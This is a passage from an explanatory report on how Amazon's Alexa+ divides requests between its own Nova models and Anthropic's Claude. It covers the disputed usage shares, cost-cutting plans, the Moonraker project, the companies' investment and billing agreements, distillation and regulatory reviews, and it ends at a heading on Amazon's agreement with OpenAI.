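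Amazon's plans changed a great deal in those months. When Reuters reported in August 2024 that Claude would be the main model, Amazon was also planning to charge $5 to $10 a month for the new Alexa, according to the passage reproduced in MacDailyNews' *After in-house AI effort fails, Amazon to turn to Anthropic’s Claude* (2024). It later abandoned that price. Amazon hadn't released Nova yet either, so a plan to rely mainly on Claude could easily have been out of date by February.

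The two sides may also have looked at different users. Employees testing restaurant bookings would make difficult requests much more often than families trying out an Echo at home. A source who knew only about the employees might assume that everyone used Alexa+ the same way.

Finally, "handled" may mean "took part in". Suppose that in 100 conversations Nova and Claude each work alone in 20 and both contribute to the other 60. Each model would then have taken part in 80, a large majority. Amazon probably didn't count this way, because it offered the 70% as a reason to think that CNBC was wrong, and it wouldn't be one if Claude could have taken part in 80% too. But the spokesperson's email is consistent with this reading.

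### How far to believe each side

Amazon has the best information, because it runs both models in its own data centres and can count every call to each. It also gave a number, a unit and a period to a news organisation it was accusing of an error, and as a listed company it would have been embarrassed if an employee had leaked a chart that contradicted them. So Nova probably did handle more than 70% of conversations by some reasonable way of counting.

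However, Amazon could choose how to count, and counting conversations favours Nova in any system that gives it the short, easy requests. Amazon sells Nova to other companies through Bedrock, and those companies might wonder why they should buy a model that Amazon's best-known AI product rarely used. But Amazon also sells Claude through Bedrock and owns part of Anthropic, so its interest isn't entirely on one side. Panos Panay, who led the redesign of Alexa, called Anthropic's model "incredible" in launch week. Amazon seems to have objected to the suggestion that Nova was unimportant rather than to praise for Claude.

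CNBC's two sources are harder to judge because readers don't know where they worked. Someone at Anthropic might have known that Alexa+ sent Claude a great many requests, but would probably not have seen how many went to Nova, and calculating a share requires both numbers. An Amazon employee could have seen both, or could have known only about one team's part of the system. The sources deserve more trust on which model ran the demonstrations than on the proportion of all questions, because anyone who helped prepare the event could have known which model it used without seeing any statistics.

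Krieger is the only named source for the claim that the system leaned toward Claude. He led Anthropic's side of the work, so he was in a position to know, but he also had a reason to present Claude as important. He had a competing reason not to contradict Anthropic's largest customer for this product, which makes the remark a little more credible if he was quoted accurately. Anthropic's refusal to comment on the CNBC report is almost no evidence either way, because it had also declined to comment on the Reuters report six months earlier.

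Nova probably handled most conversations in early 2025, and Claude probably handled most of the difficult ones. The Wall Street Journal described the same division of labour a year later. The claim that Claude handled the vast majority of all questions is probably wrong for February 2025, although it may have been right some months earlier. The evidence does not show what share of questions Claude handles now.

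Few customers would choose a speaker by the supplier of its model, so Amazon's spokesperson was partly right that they have no reason to care. But people pay for Alexa+, or keep Prime for it, partly because of tasks like those shown at the launch event. If Claude performs most of those tasks, replacing it could affect the features Amazon advertises much more than a 28% share of conversations would suggest.

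### What data would settle it

Amazon could settle most of the dispute by publishing how many requests in a given month used Nova, Claude, both, or no language model. Some commands fall in the last group because Alexa+ handles them with small, single-purpose models. If Amazon included those commands in its total, Claude's share could be well below 30% even with Nova at 70%, because some of the remaining requests would have used neither model.

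The table would also need to separate the steps, so that a model that only selected the expert wasn't counted as producing the whole answer. It would list each model's input and output token counts. Amazon would need to define "complex" before looking at the results, and the number of APIs a request needs would be a crude but workable measure. With figures for February 2025 and February 2026, readers could see whether Nova had taken over harder requests or only more of the easy ones.

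Even without a full table, Amazon could clear up much of the dispute by explaining how it counts conversations that use both Nova and Claude. If it counts them for Nova alone, the 70% could include a large amount of processing by Claude. If it leaves them out or counts them for Claude, Nova's role is larger than the figure suggests.

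## The cost review that moved requests away from Claude

In late 2025 and early 2026, Amazon was planning to send fewer Alexa+ requests to Claude because the assistant cost too much to run. Business Insider reported the plan in July 2026, based on internal documents. Amazon expected Alexa+ to incur about $1.7 billion in AWS costs in 2026, nearly triple the previous year's total. The cost per user was 60% above Amazon's target. The company thought it could save about $450 million.

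The total was growing partly because Amazon was about to open Alexa+ to the whole United States. People also talk to the new assistant more, and each extra conversation adds to Amazon's inference bill. Cost per user is therefore a better guide than the total to whether Alexa+ was too expensive. If 50 million people used it in 2026, $1.7 billion would come to $34 per user, against a target of about $21.

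The planned savings of $450 million, or 26% of $1.7 billion, would probably not have been enough. If the 60% refers to the same projection, they would still have left the cost per user about 18% above the target. Amazon would have had to save nearly $640 million to reach the target.

Amazon planned to send more requests to its own models and keep Claude for complex reasoning. It would also use caching and fixed responses for predictable requests, and get more work out of each chip.

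### What a smaller share for Claude would save

Moving a few requests away from an expensive model can save a lot of money. Suppose Claude costs ten times as much per request as Amazon's own model and handles 30 of every 100 requests. If a request to Amazon's model costs 1 unit, Claude's 30 requests cost 300 units and the other 70 cost 70, so Claude accounts for about 81% of the model cost. The 30% is a starting assumption based on Amazon's statement, quoted by PYMNTS, that Nova handled over 70% of conversations in early 2025.

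If Amazon cuts Claude's share to 20 requests, Claude costs 200 units and Amazon's model costs 80. The total falls about 24%, from 370 units to 280, although 90% of the requests go to the same model as before.

The result depends heavily on the price gap, which varies with the models Amazon compares. At list prices, Claude Haiku 4.5 costs two to three times as much per token as Nova 2 Lite, while a typical request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost more than 80 times as much as one to Nova Micro.

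| Cost of a Claude request, compared with an in-house one | Claude's share of cost at 30% of requests | Saving if Claude falls to 20% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 46% | 8% |
| 5 times | 68% | 18% |
| 10 times | 81% | 24% |
| 50 times | 96% | 31% |

The saving can never exceed a third, because Claude would keep two thirds of its requests.

Amazon would also want to move the easiest requests first, and these tend to be short. If the ten requests it moved were half as long as average, they would cost 5 units each with Claude and half a unit each with Amazon's model. Moving them would save 45 units, or 12% of the total.

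The 24% in the illustration and the 26% that Amazon hoped to save measure different things. Amazon did not plan to save the $450 million by moving requests alone, and an AWS bill normally covers other services, such as storage. If language models made up only half of the $1.7 billion, Amazon would have to cut their cost by 53% to save $450 million. With a tenfold price gap, doing that by moving requests alone would require reducing Claude's share of requests from 30% to about 8%.

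### When the cheaper model costs more

These calculations assume that Amazon's model does the job as well as Claude did. The News International's *AI's new metric* (2026), which covered the leaked documents, described Amazon's models as weaker than Anthropic's. The newspaper also asked two people in the industry about the trade-off.

Kylan Gibbs, chief executive of the voice AI company Inworld, thought Amazon was doing what the rest of the industry does. More models are now good enough for everyday business use, so companies have less reason to pay for the best one. Inworld has separate research teams that work only on making its models cheaper and faster. Gibbs sells voice models, so he has an interest in this view, but AWS makes the same case to its customers. *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AWS announced cost controls and model routing for Bedrock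 on 1 December 2026, arguing that not every task needs a frontier model.

Peter Gostev of Arena AI was more cautious. He said that comparing models by cost-effectiveness is harder than comparing their performance, because the cost of a task depends on four things:

- how reliably the model completes it
- what the model charges to read the request and write the answer
- how much earlier processing it can reuse
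- how many extra operations it needs

A model with a low price per token can therefore cost more per task if it has to try several times.

The price gap also affects how much this matters. Suppose Amazon's model tries every request first, and Claude takes over whenever it fails. If Claude costs ten times as much, Amazon still saves money when its model fails half the time. A request then costs 1 unit for the first attempt plus an average of 5 for Claude, compared with 10 for Claude alone. If Claude costs only twice as much, the same failure rate cancels the saving. Amazon pays 1 unit for the first attempt and an average of 1 for Claude, the same as using Claude alone, and half the customers have to wait for a second attempt.

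In a home, the system may not detect that it has failed until the customer says "no, the other light." Handling the correction requires more inference. It could also count as extra use, depending on how Amazon measures it, so the number of conversations is a poor way to check whether a cheaper model is good enough.

### Requests that need little or no inference

The second measure covers requests with predictable answers. According to TechNews, Amazon wanted to avoid unnecessary inference by using caching and more deterministic responses, meaning that the same input always gives the same output.

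Prompt caching, which Alexa+ already used, only makes a request cheaper, because the model still has to read the new part of the prompt and write an answer. With a fixed response, Alexa+ may not need a language model at all. When somebody sets a ten-minute timer, ordinary software can start it and insert the number into a prepared sentence. Alexa+ could also store whole answers. The height of Mount Everest is the same for every household, and a weather forecast for one town could serve everyone there for several minutes. But whether the front door is locked depends on the household and the moment, so a stored answer would be useless and possibly dangerous.

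Fixed responses probably save less money per request than moving work away from Claude, because the predictable requests are the ones a cheap model can already handle. In the example with a tenfold price gap, moving a request from Claude to Amazon's model saves 9 units, while replacing a request to Amazon's model with a fixed response saves at most 1. But a voice assistant gets an enormous number of predictable requests. If half of the 80 requests left with Amazon's model could get fixed responses without using a model, the total cost would fall from 280 units to 240.

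Customers may well prefer this for timers, alarms and lights, but it could bring back some of classic Alexa's rigidity. A rule that matches "set a timer for ten minutes" may miss "give me ten minutes for the pasta", so the system needs to pass unfamiliar requests to a language model.

### More work from each chip

Amazon also planned to shorten response times and raise throughput, the number of requests a chip can process in a given time. A chip costs about the same per hour whether it is busy or idle, so higher throughput lowers the cost of each request. If a chip handles 50% more requests per hour, each request costs a third less.

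One common way to do this is batching, which means processing several customers' requests together. To write a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes much of the time. With batching, it can read them once for all the requests. But a request may have to wait for others to join the batch, and a large batch takes longer to process. The delay matters little to a company that analyses documents overnight, but someone asking Alexa+ to turn on the kitchen light notices an extra half second.

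Amazon would therefore find it hard to improve both throughput and response times through batching alone. Smaller models can help with both because a chip has fewer parameters to read, and shorter prompts and answers can help too. Moving a request from a large model to a small one also frees time on Amazon's chips, which is one way the measures support each other.

Using chips more efficiently can save only a limited amount, because Amazon needs enough of them for the busiest hour. People use Alexa+ more at breakfast than at three in the morning, so some chips will be idle at night unless Amazon uses them for other work.

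### How much of the plan Amazon carried out

Accounts of the Business Insider article differ on how far Amazon had reduced Alexa's reliance on Anthropic. 东方财富网's *报道：亚马逊已对Alexa进行重新设计* (2026), a one-sentence item published on a Chinese financial site on 23 July, reported that Amazon had already redesigned Alexa to depend less on Anthropic. The News International wrote that Amazon was sending more traffic to its own models, while TechNews wrote that it had begun to do so. All three relied on the same reporting, so they do not confirm one another.

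The safest reading is that Amazon had begun to move requests away from Claude. The documents date from around the time Alexa+ opened nationally, when the $1.7 billion was still a projection and Amazon only hoped for the $450 million. Amazon has not published how much it saved or what share of requests it moved. It planned from the start to keep Claude for complex reasoning, so Business Insider's headline phrase "weaned off" is too strong if it means that Alexa+ stopped using Claude. Amazon's launch page still named Anthropic's models after Amazon revised it in September.

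A columnist and Amazon's own testers had reported trouble with routine tasks by October 2025, before the cost review or just as it began, so the cost review may not explain the poor results that some reviewers got in 2026. To learn whether the change made Alexa+ worse, Amazon would have to give the same requests to the old and new mix of models and compare the results.

### Moonraker, a reason to use Claude more

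While Amazon looked for savings, it was working on a version of Alexa that would need more expensive reasoning. Business Insider reported in July 2026 on Moonraker, an unreleased project that would let Alexa complete several linked actions from one request. The Next Web's *Amazon’s secret ‘Moonraker’ project pushes Alexa into the AI-agent race* gives the example "book me a ride and text my friend". The example resembles the lunch example that Amazon gave for Alexa+ in February 2025.

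A planning document from early 2026 described Moonraker as the "highest cost" new initiative in Alexa+. Amazon projected that Moonraker would need more than $100 million for graphics processors (GPUs) in 2026 alone, about 6% of the expected AWS bill. The document also raised the possibility of delaying or scaling back the project. Some Amazon leaders thought the team had already overspent on Alexa's models, and a person familiar with the matter called the running costs a growing concern. Amazon declined to comment.

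Engineers tested Moonraker with one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, which they used for advanced reasoning and visual responses. *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks* (Bonggolto, 2026) uses the less specific phrase "more advanced AI models from Anthropic". Sonnet is the mid-sized Claude model, so the tests do not show that Amazon needed Anthropic's largest models.

The $100 million may not be the cost of using Claude. Amazon had lined up hundreds of Nvidia GPUs for the project, but neither account specifies which models would run on them. The projection probably also allowed for many more chips if Amazon released Moonraker to customers. With 500 GPUs, $100 million would be $200,000 per chip, or about $23 for every hour of the year, which is more than companies usually pay to rent one.

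Moonraker fits the plan to reserve Claude for complex reasoning, but it would create more of that work. Claude could then handle a smaller share of requests and still cost Amazon as much. In the illustration, Amazon saved 90 units by cutting Claude's share from 30 requests to 20. Suppose people now add two multi-step tasks for every 100 ordinary requests, and each costs five times as much as an ordinary Claude request because the model has to plan, act and check the result several times. These two tasks would add 100 units. Claude would handle only 22 of 102 requests but cost 300 units, as much as before the cut. The total would be 380, slightly more than the original 370.

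The Next Web reported in June that Amazon will pay for Claude by the token from 2027, so each extra round in a task will add to the bill. Amazon could reduce the cost by having Claude plan the task and a smaller model carry out the simple steps. For the ride and the text message, Claude might decide that the message should wait until the driver has accepted, and a Nova model might write "I'm on my way."

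### The small model that sorts Amazon's tickets

Another part of Amazon has gone further and replaced Claude entirely. Strands Agents' *Amazon saves millions by replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Strands Decider* (November 2026) described how two Amazon engineers had replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a decision model in one of the world's largest internal ticketing systems. Each ticket records a problem, such as a broken laptop, and the system labels it so that it reaches the right team. Strands is a set of AWS tools for building AI agents, so the post was also advertising one of its publisher's own products.

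According to Faisal (2026) in *AWS Ships Strands Decider v2*, the ticketing team reported that the change had cut its labelling costs by 98%. The "millions" in the headline are small compared with the Alexa bill. Even $9 million would be only 2% of the $450 million that Amazon hoped to save on Alexa+.

A decision model is so cheap partly because it doesn't generate text. A developer gives it a situation and up to 255 options, and it calculates a probability for each option in a single pass through the model. A language model that writes its answer needs another pass for every token. Decision models can also be much smaller than Sonnet. AWS released a second version of Decider on 23 November in five sizes, all built on Google's Gemma 4, and the smallest can run without a GPU.

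Ticket sorting suits this method because somebody can list all the possible answers in advance. Engineers can also test the model on old tickets, since they know which team eventually solved each problem. If the model sends a ticket to the wrong team, that team can forward it.

Open conversation has none of these advantages. When a customer says "I'm bored", there is no complete list of good replies, and people may disagree about which is best. The customer may then refer to something said earlier. A decision model could choose "suggest some music" from a list, but another model or a prepared script would have to write the suggestion. Even a reminder is awkward, because a day has 1,440 minutes, far more than the 255 options. The developer would have to split the choice into hours and minutes, and something else would still have to write the message.

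Like classic Alexa, Decider matches requests to a list of actions that people wrote beforehand. Because it is built on a modern language model, it may be much better at recognising that "it looks dark in here" belongs with "turn on a light". But it can't choose an action that nobody has put on the list.

The method could still be useful for some steps inside Alexa+. AWS promotes Decider for choosing which tool an agent should call and whether a request needs a large or small model. Alexa+ makes much the same decisions when it selects an expert and a model. If choosing the expert made up a quarter of a request's model cost, cutting the cost of that step by 98% would lower the total by about 25%. Amazon has not said that Alexa+ uses Decider. Choosing the wrong expert would also matter more than misdirecting a ticket, because Alexa+ can hardly recover from it.

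## What Amazon and Anthropic have agreed, and how Amazon pays for Claude

Amazon pays Anthropic when Alexa+ sends a request to Claude. Amazon owns about 15% of Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud, so some of what Amazon pays comes back. The Alexa team sees only its own bill, so a saving that looks large to the team may be smaller for Amazon as a whole.

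### The investments, in order

Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic, of up to $4 billion, in September 2023 and promised another $4 billion in November 2024. It paid the $8 billion total in instalments between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the quarterly report described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon invested through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

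The two companies made a much larger agreement in April 2026. Amazon announced that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Anthropic said the deal would secure up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Amazon would invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more.

The documents Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, show that Amazon's investment is tied more closely to the companies' commercial agreements than the announcement suggests. The announcement, reprinted as Channel Post MEA's *Amazon and Anthropic Deepen their Collaboration*, introduces the investment with "Separately" and ties the later money to "certain commercial milestones". Amazon had provided $5 billion of the additional $20 billion by the end of June. The remaining $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5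 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity under those agreements, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

The filings also show that Anthropic's commitment of "more than $100 billion" is for at least $110 billion, to be spent with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Anthropic must pay any shortfall, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that this comes to $11 billion a year and about 19% of all the future business that AWS had under contract at the end of September.

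The deal is partly circular, because Amazon is giving Anthropic money to spend on Amazon's own products. But even if Amazon invests the full $25 billion from the April agreement, that will cover less than a quarter of the $110 billion. Anthropic has to get the rest from its customers and other investors.

### A large stake without a vote

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Amazon held 14.6% of the company at that point, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offering price of $83, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were worth about $161 billion.

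By then Amazon had put about $18 billion into Anthropic, but part of that paid for notes it has not yet exchanged for shares. If Amazon exchanged them all, it would own 23.6% of Anthropic. A 12% cap in its agreement prevents this, although Amazon could waive it. Lichtenberg doesn't explain how Amazon can own 14.6% under a 12% cap, but the two percentages are probably based on different counts of Anthropic's shares. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, including some that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be about 11% of that total.

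None of this gives Amazon much say in how Anthropic operates. Amazon's shares carry no vote except where the law requires one, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company formed by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the directors. If Amazon sells shares to an unrelated buyer, those shares generally become ordinary voting shares.

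Amazon therefore can't order Anthropic to charge the Alexa team less. Its influence comes from its contracts, because Anthropic needs Amazon's chips and reaches many of its customers through AWS.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic is also far larger than its spending on Alexa+. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other pre-tax income for the second quarter of 2026, primarily from its Anthropic investments. That is more than 30 times the $1.7 billion that Amazon expected Alexa+ to cost in AWS services over the whole year. These are gains on paper, and the two companies disagree about their size. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that on 30 September Amazon valued its notes at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion, a difference of about nine times the projected Alexa+ bill.

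### Amazon's four roles

Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and gains when the company becomes more valuable.

Amazon also sells computing power to Anthropic. Anthropic trains and runs Claude partly on Trainium chips, which Amazon designs, and was using more than a million Trainium2 chips in April. Anthropic's engineers talk almost daily with engineers at Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip business, so Amazon gets advice on its next chips as well as revenue.

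Amazon resells Claude to other companies through Bedrock. More than 100,000 customers were running Claude on AWS by April. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explains that when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company's marketplace, the cloud company bills the customer, takes a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Between January and September 2026, Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue from sales of this kind through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, four times the 11% share of 2023. Anthropic hasn't published Amazon's share of that total.

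Amazon is also a customer. The April announcement says Amazon's developers and engineers can build with Claude "to improve customer experiences across Amazon's businesses", which would cover Alexa+. It also names Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, and Quick, its assistant for office work, among the products that use Claude. According to The Next Web, the technology news site The Information listed Kiro, Quick and Alexa for Shopping, which is separate from Alexa+, as products that rely on Claude.

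These roles give Amazon conflicting interests. As a customer, it wants Claude to be cheap, but a higher price could increase its fees as a reseller and the value of its stake as an investor. Amazon also makes Nova, which competes with Claude. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

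### Where one dollar goes

Suppose AWS charges the Alexa team $1 for using Claude and keeps 20 cents as a fee. The fee is invented, because neither company has said whether AWS takes one when the buyer is another part of Amazon. The other proportions are rounded from the companies' accounts. Sean calculated that Anthropic spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which the example rounds to 60 cents. Amazon (2026) reported AWS operating income of $14.2 billion on sales of $37.6 billion in the first quarter, or about 38 cents per dollar, which the example rounds to 40 cents. The example also assumes that Anthropic rents the computers for this work from AWS.

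1. AWS charges the Alexa team $1 and keeps 20 cents, which never leave Amazon.
2. AWS sends the other 80 cents to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic pays 48 cents back to AWS for computing.
4. AWS spends 29 of those 48 cents on chips, electricity and other costs, and keeps 19 cents as profit.
5. Anthropic has 32 cents left for its other expenses, such as salaries.

A dollar on the Alexa team's bill costs Amazon about 61 cents, because Anthropic keeps 32 cents and AWS spends 29 cents.

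This changes what Amazon gains by moving a request to Nova. Suppose AWS charges the team 10 cents for the same work with a Nova model and spends 6 cents doing it. The team saves 90 cents, but Amazon saves only 55. Moving the request is still worthwhile if Nova does the job well enough, but an internal cost review that counts only the team's savings would overstate the benefit to Amazon.

Amazon's real cost could also be higher than 61 cents. Anthropic owes AWS a minimum payment whether or not it uses the computers. If Anthropic's spending is below that minimum, it would have had to pay the 48 cents anyway, so the request brings Amazon no additional revenue. The request would then cost Amazon the full 80 cents it sent to Anthropic, plus any extra expense from running the chips.

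If AWS has more demand for chips than it can meet, each hour a chip spends on Alexa+ is an hour AWS can't sell to another customer. Amazon's cost then also includes the profit it would have made from that sale, although this won't appear on any bill. Nova requests use Amazon's chips too, so a smaller Nova model helps partly by using them for less time.

Amazon's share of the dollar as an investor is the hardest to estimate, because Amazon doesn't receive a percentage of Anthropic's sales. It gains only if Anthropic eventually pays dividends or if the shares rise and Amazon sells some. At the offering price, Amazon's shares were worth about $2.40 for every dollar of Anthropic's annual revenue, based on the third quarter. That doesn't mean Amazon makes $2.40 whenever it spends a dollar on Claude. Investors are likely to value sales to outside customers more highly than sales to a part-owner,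 and Amazon can't use an unrealised gain to pay AWS's running costs, such as electricity.

When its remaining loans to Anthropic fall due, Amazon can also choose to recover some of the money by reducing what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. If those agreements include its purchases of Claude, which Zinner's account doesn't specify, Amazon could pay for Claude by cancelling debt instead of sending cash. Each dollar's worth of Claude that the Alexa team used would still cost Amazon a dollar that Anthropic owed it. Amazon has little reason to do this while Anthropic's shares are so valuable. The loans came to $6.2 billion in the October filing, while the shares that Amazon could still get for its notes after the offering were worth about $128 billion.

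### Free capacity, then hours, then tokens

Amazon's initial investment entitled it to some free Anthropic capacity over 18 months, according to one of CNBC's unnamed sources in the report carried by NBC Miami. By late February 2025 that arrangement had expired and the companies were renegotiating. An 18-month period starting at the September 2023 announcement would have ended in late March, so either the period began earlier or Amazon had used up its allowance.

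If the source is right, the free period covered most of the time Amazon spent rebuilding Alexa. The team could have tested Claude on difficult requests and designed parts of the system around it without paying its full price. The allowance ended just before Amazon began giving customers early access, when use would start to grow. This may help explain why cost became such a concern later in 2025, although nobody has reported what Amazon paid after the allowance ended.

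Amazon pays for Anthropic's models by the hour of computing. From 2027, it will instead pay for the tokens the models process, according to The Decoder's *Amazon engineers are reportedly distilling Anthropic models to cut costs*, which summarises a report by The Information. The Information reported that the change could raise Amazon's costs sharply.

The two methods differ in who benefits when a computer does more work. Suppose, using invented prices, that computing costs either $10 an hour or $1 per million tokens.

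| Tokens processed in an hour | Cost per million, billed by the hour | Cost per million, billed by the token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| 10 million | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 20 million | $0.50 | $1.00 |

With hourly billing, Amazon saves money when its engineers get more tokens out of each hour, for instance through batching. With per-token billing, that saving goes to whoever pays for the computer. Amazon planned to cut the cost of Alexa+ partly by getting more work from each chip. From 2027, this would no longer reduce what Amazon pays for Claude, though it would still make Nova cheaper to run.

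Shorter prompts become more valuable under the new method. If engineers remove 1,000 tokens from a 5,000-token prompt, Amazon pays for a fifth less input on every request. With hourly billing, the same cut saves money only if it lets Amazon pay for fewer hours.

An Amazon spokesperson said the changes from the expanded partnership would not raise Amazon's costs. This could be true, because the effect on costs depends on the price per token and how busy the computers are. If Amazon has been paying for computers that sit idle at night, it could save money by paying only for the tokens it uses. In the example, it would save money whenever the computers process fewer than 10 million tokens an hour on average.

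The spokesperson may also have meant the price per token, while The Information meant the total bill. If Alexa+ customers talk to the assistant twice as much in 2027, Amazon could pay less per token and still spend more on Claude. Anthropic responded that its prices have fallen relative to what its models can do, but that doesn't settle the matter either. A better model at the same price is a better deal only if Amazon needs the improvement, and it may not for requests like turning on a lamp.

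Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the contract. Anthropic published 33 exhibits with its October filing, but none of those that Rijo lists appears to set the price Amazon pays for Claude. It is also unclear how AWS charges the Alexa team internally. Amazon could change what it pays Anthropic in 2027 without changing what the team is charged, or it could apply the new method to its internal charges too, which would give each team a reason to use fewer tokens.

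### Training smaller models on Claude's answers

According to The Decoder's summary, some Amazon engineers were already distilling Anthropic's models (training smaller models on their outputs) in order to use Claude less. A person familiar with the matter said Amazon has "certain rights" to do this. AWS's ordinary customers can't do the same through Bedrock's distillation service, which supports Amazon's Nova models and Meta's Llama models but not Claude.

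For a voice assistant, the process might begin with a million past requests. Claude would choose the expert, the API and the parameters for each one. Engineers would discard the answers they knew to be wrong and train a small model to reproduce the rest. The small model could lack much of Claude's general knowledge and still learn that "it's freezing in here" probably calls for the thermostat.

The savings could be large. A long prompt to Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs about 1.6 cents at list price, so Claude's answers to a million requests would cost about $16,000. If the small model cost as little to run as Nova Micro, Amazon would recover that sum roughly a million requests after the small model took over. Training and testing would add to the cost, but an assistant with tens of millions of users gets a million requests very quickly.

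Distillation works best for narrow, repetitive tasks, so it suits choosing lamps better than planning a family's holiday. The small model learns Claude's mistakes along with its good answers, and it may fail on requests unlike any in its training data. When Amazon adds an expert or changes an API, engineers have to produce new examples.

The change in billing gives Amazon a reason to do this work before 2027. If it is paying for computers that sit idle at night, it can use them to have Claude answer training examples at little extra cost. Once it pays by the token, every example will add to the bill.

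The Decoder says that the smaller, distilled models are for internal use, but it isn't clear whether that includes an assistant in customers' homes. No one has reported whether Amazon may keep using a distilled model if its contract with Anthropic ends. No one has reported that Alexa+ uses one, either.

If it does, Claude's role would become harder to measure. Amazon could train a Nova model on Claude's answers and count every conversation that model handles as Nova's. Claude's share of conversations would fall, even though the Nova model had learned much of what it knew from Claude.

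### What competition authorities found

Authorities in two countries examined the partnership before the April 2026 agreement. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that it could not investigate the partnership under its merger rules. Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, and the two companies' combined share of supply did not reach 25%, the other possible basis for an investigation. Because the decision rested on these thresholds, it didn't establish that the partnership was harmless to competition.

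Anthropic's revenue had reached $17 billion a quarter by the third quarter of 2026, so the authority would now find it hard to dismiss a new case on the grounds that Anthropic's UK sales were small. It would still have to show that Amazon had gained enough influence over Anthropic for the deal to count as a merger. Amazon's shares carry no votes, which makes that harder to show, but the ten-year computing contract might make it easier.

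In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. They found that the three cloud companies had obtained significant financial rights and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control, and that the AI developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers, limit other companies' access to chips and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors would not have. The report did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law.

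Anthropic now describes some of the same risks in its prospectus. It says that selling through the cloud companies gives them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and that those companies may use what they learn to improve competing products. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so this isn't evidence that Amazon has misused this information. But Amazon does see how much its customers spend on Claude while it is trying to sell them Nova. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC inquiry as the agency's chair, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, Lichtenberg reports.

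### Rivalry and new business in 2026

The Next Web described the relationship as "more adversarial" by June 2026. It reported that the US government had ordered Anthropic to shut down its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told officials that Amazon researchers had obtained information from Fable 5 that was useful for cyberattacks.

Anthropic had meanwhile become less dependent on Amazon for computing. It has agreed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. That is about 10% more than its commitment to Amazon, but over a shorter period, so it averages $16.5 billion a year, compared with $11 billion for Amazon. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031 for capacity on Google's chips, from suppliers that include Google.

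The Information had earlier put the Google commitment at $200 billion over five years. That differs from the figure in the filing, but Zinner notes that the two may cover different agreements. Google, also an investor, owned 13.4% of Anthropic when the shares began trading, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had committed up to $40 billion in April, the same month as Amazon's deal.

Amazon's $110 billion is about 12% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has signed for in computing and infrastructure. More of the total goes to Google's chips and to SpaceX than to Amazon, according to *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (Bishop, 2026). In the April announcement, Amazon still called AWS Anthropic's "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads". Both can be true because the $895.4 billion includes capacity that suppliers have yet to deliver and agreements that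 Anthropic can leave early. Either side can cancel the SpaceX contracts, worth up to $120.5 billion, at 90 days' notice from early 2027, but Anthropic can't leave Amazon as easily.

Anthropic having a second large supplier of computing power could help Alexa+. If Anthropic can train and run Claude on Google's chips, it may have more of Amazon's capacity available for requests that come through Bedrock. But it also has less reason to give Amazon a special price, since it can get computing power elsewhere.

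After the share sale, on 2 December 2026, the companies announced that customers could for the first time run Claude in their own data centres (Amazon, *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026). The customer provides the building and the power, and AWS installs and operates the computers. This is meant for organisations such as governments and banks that must keep certain data on their own premises. The Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras are among those considering it. The companies also released a preview of Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which lets customers build agents with Anthropic's software on a service that AWS runs.

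Both products let Amazon earn money from Claude in new ways, by selling computing, cloud services and access to the model. Amazon can therefore send fewer Alexa+ requests to Claude while encouraging its cloud customers to use Claude more.

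## Amazon's other options

While Amazon was moving Alexa+ requests away from Claude, it also changed which other models the assistant could run on. On 27 February 2026, three weeks after Alexa+ opened to the whole United States, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. That summer it began retiring most of its flagship Nova models, and in December it released a new model called Ergo. As of early December, Amazon did not appear to have announced that Alexa+ uses Ergo or any OpenAI model.

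### The agreement with OpenAI

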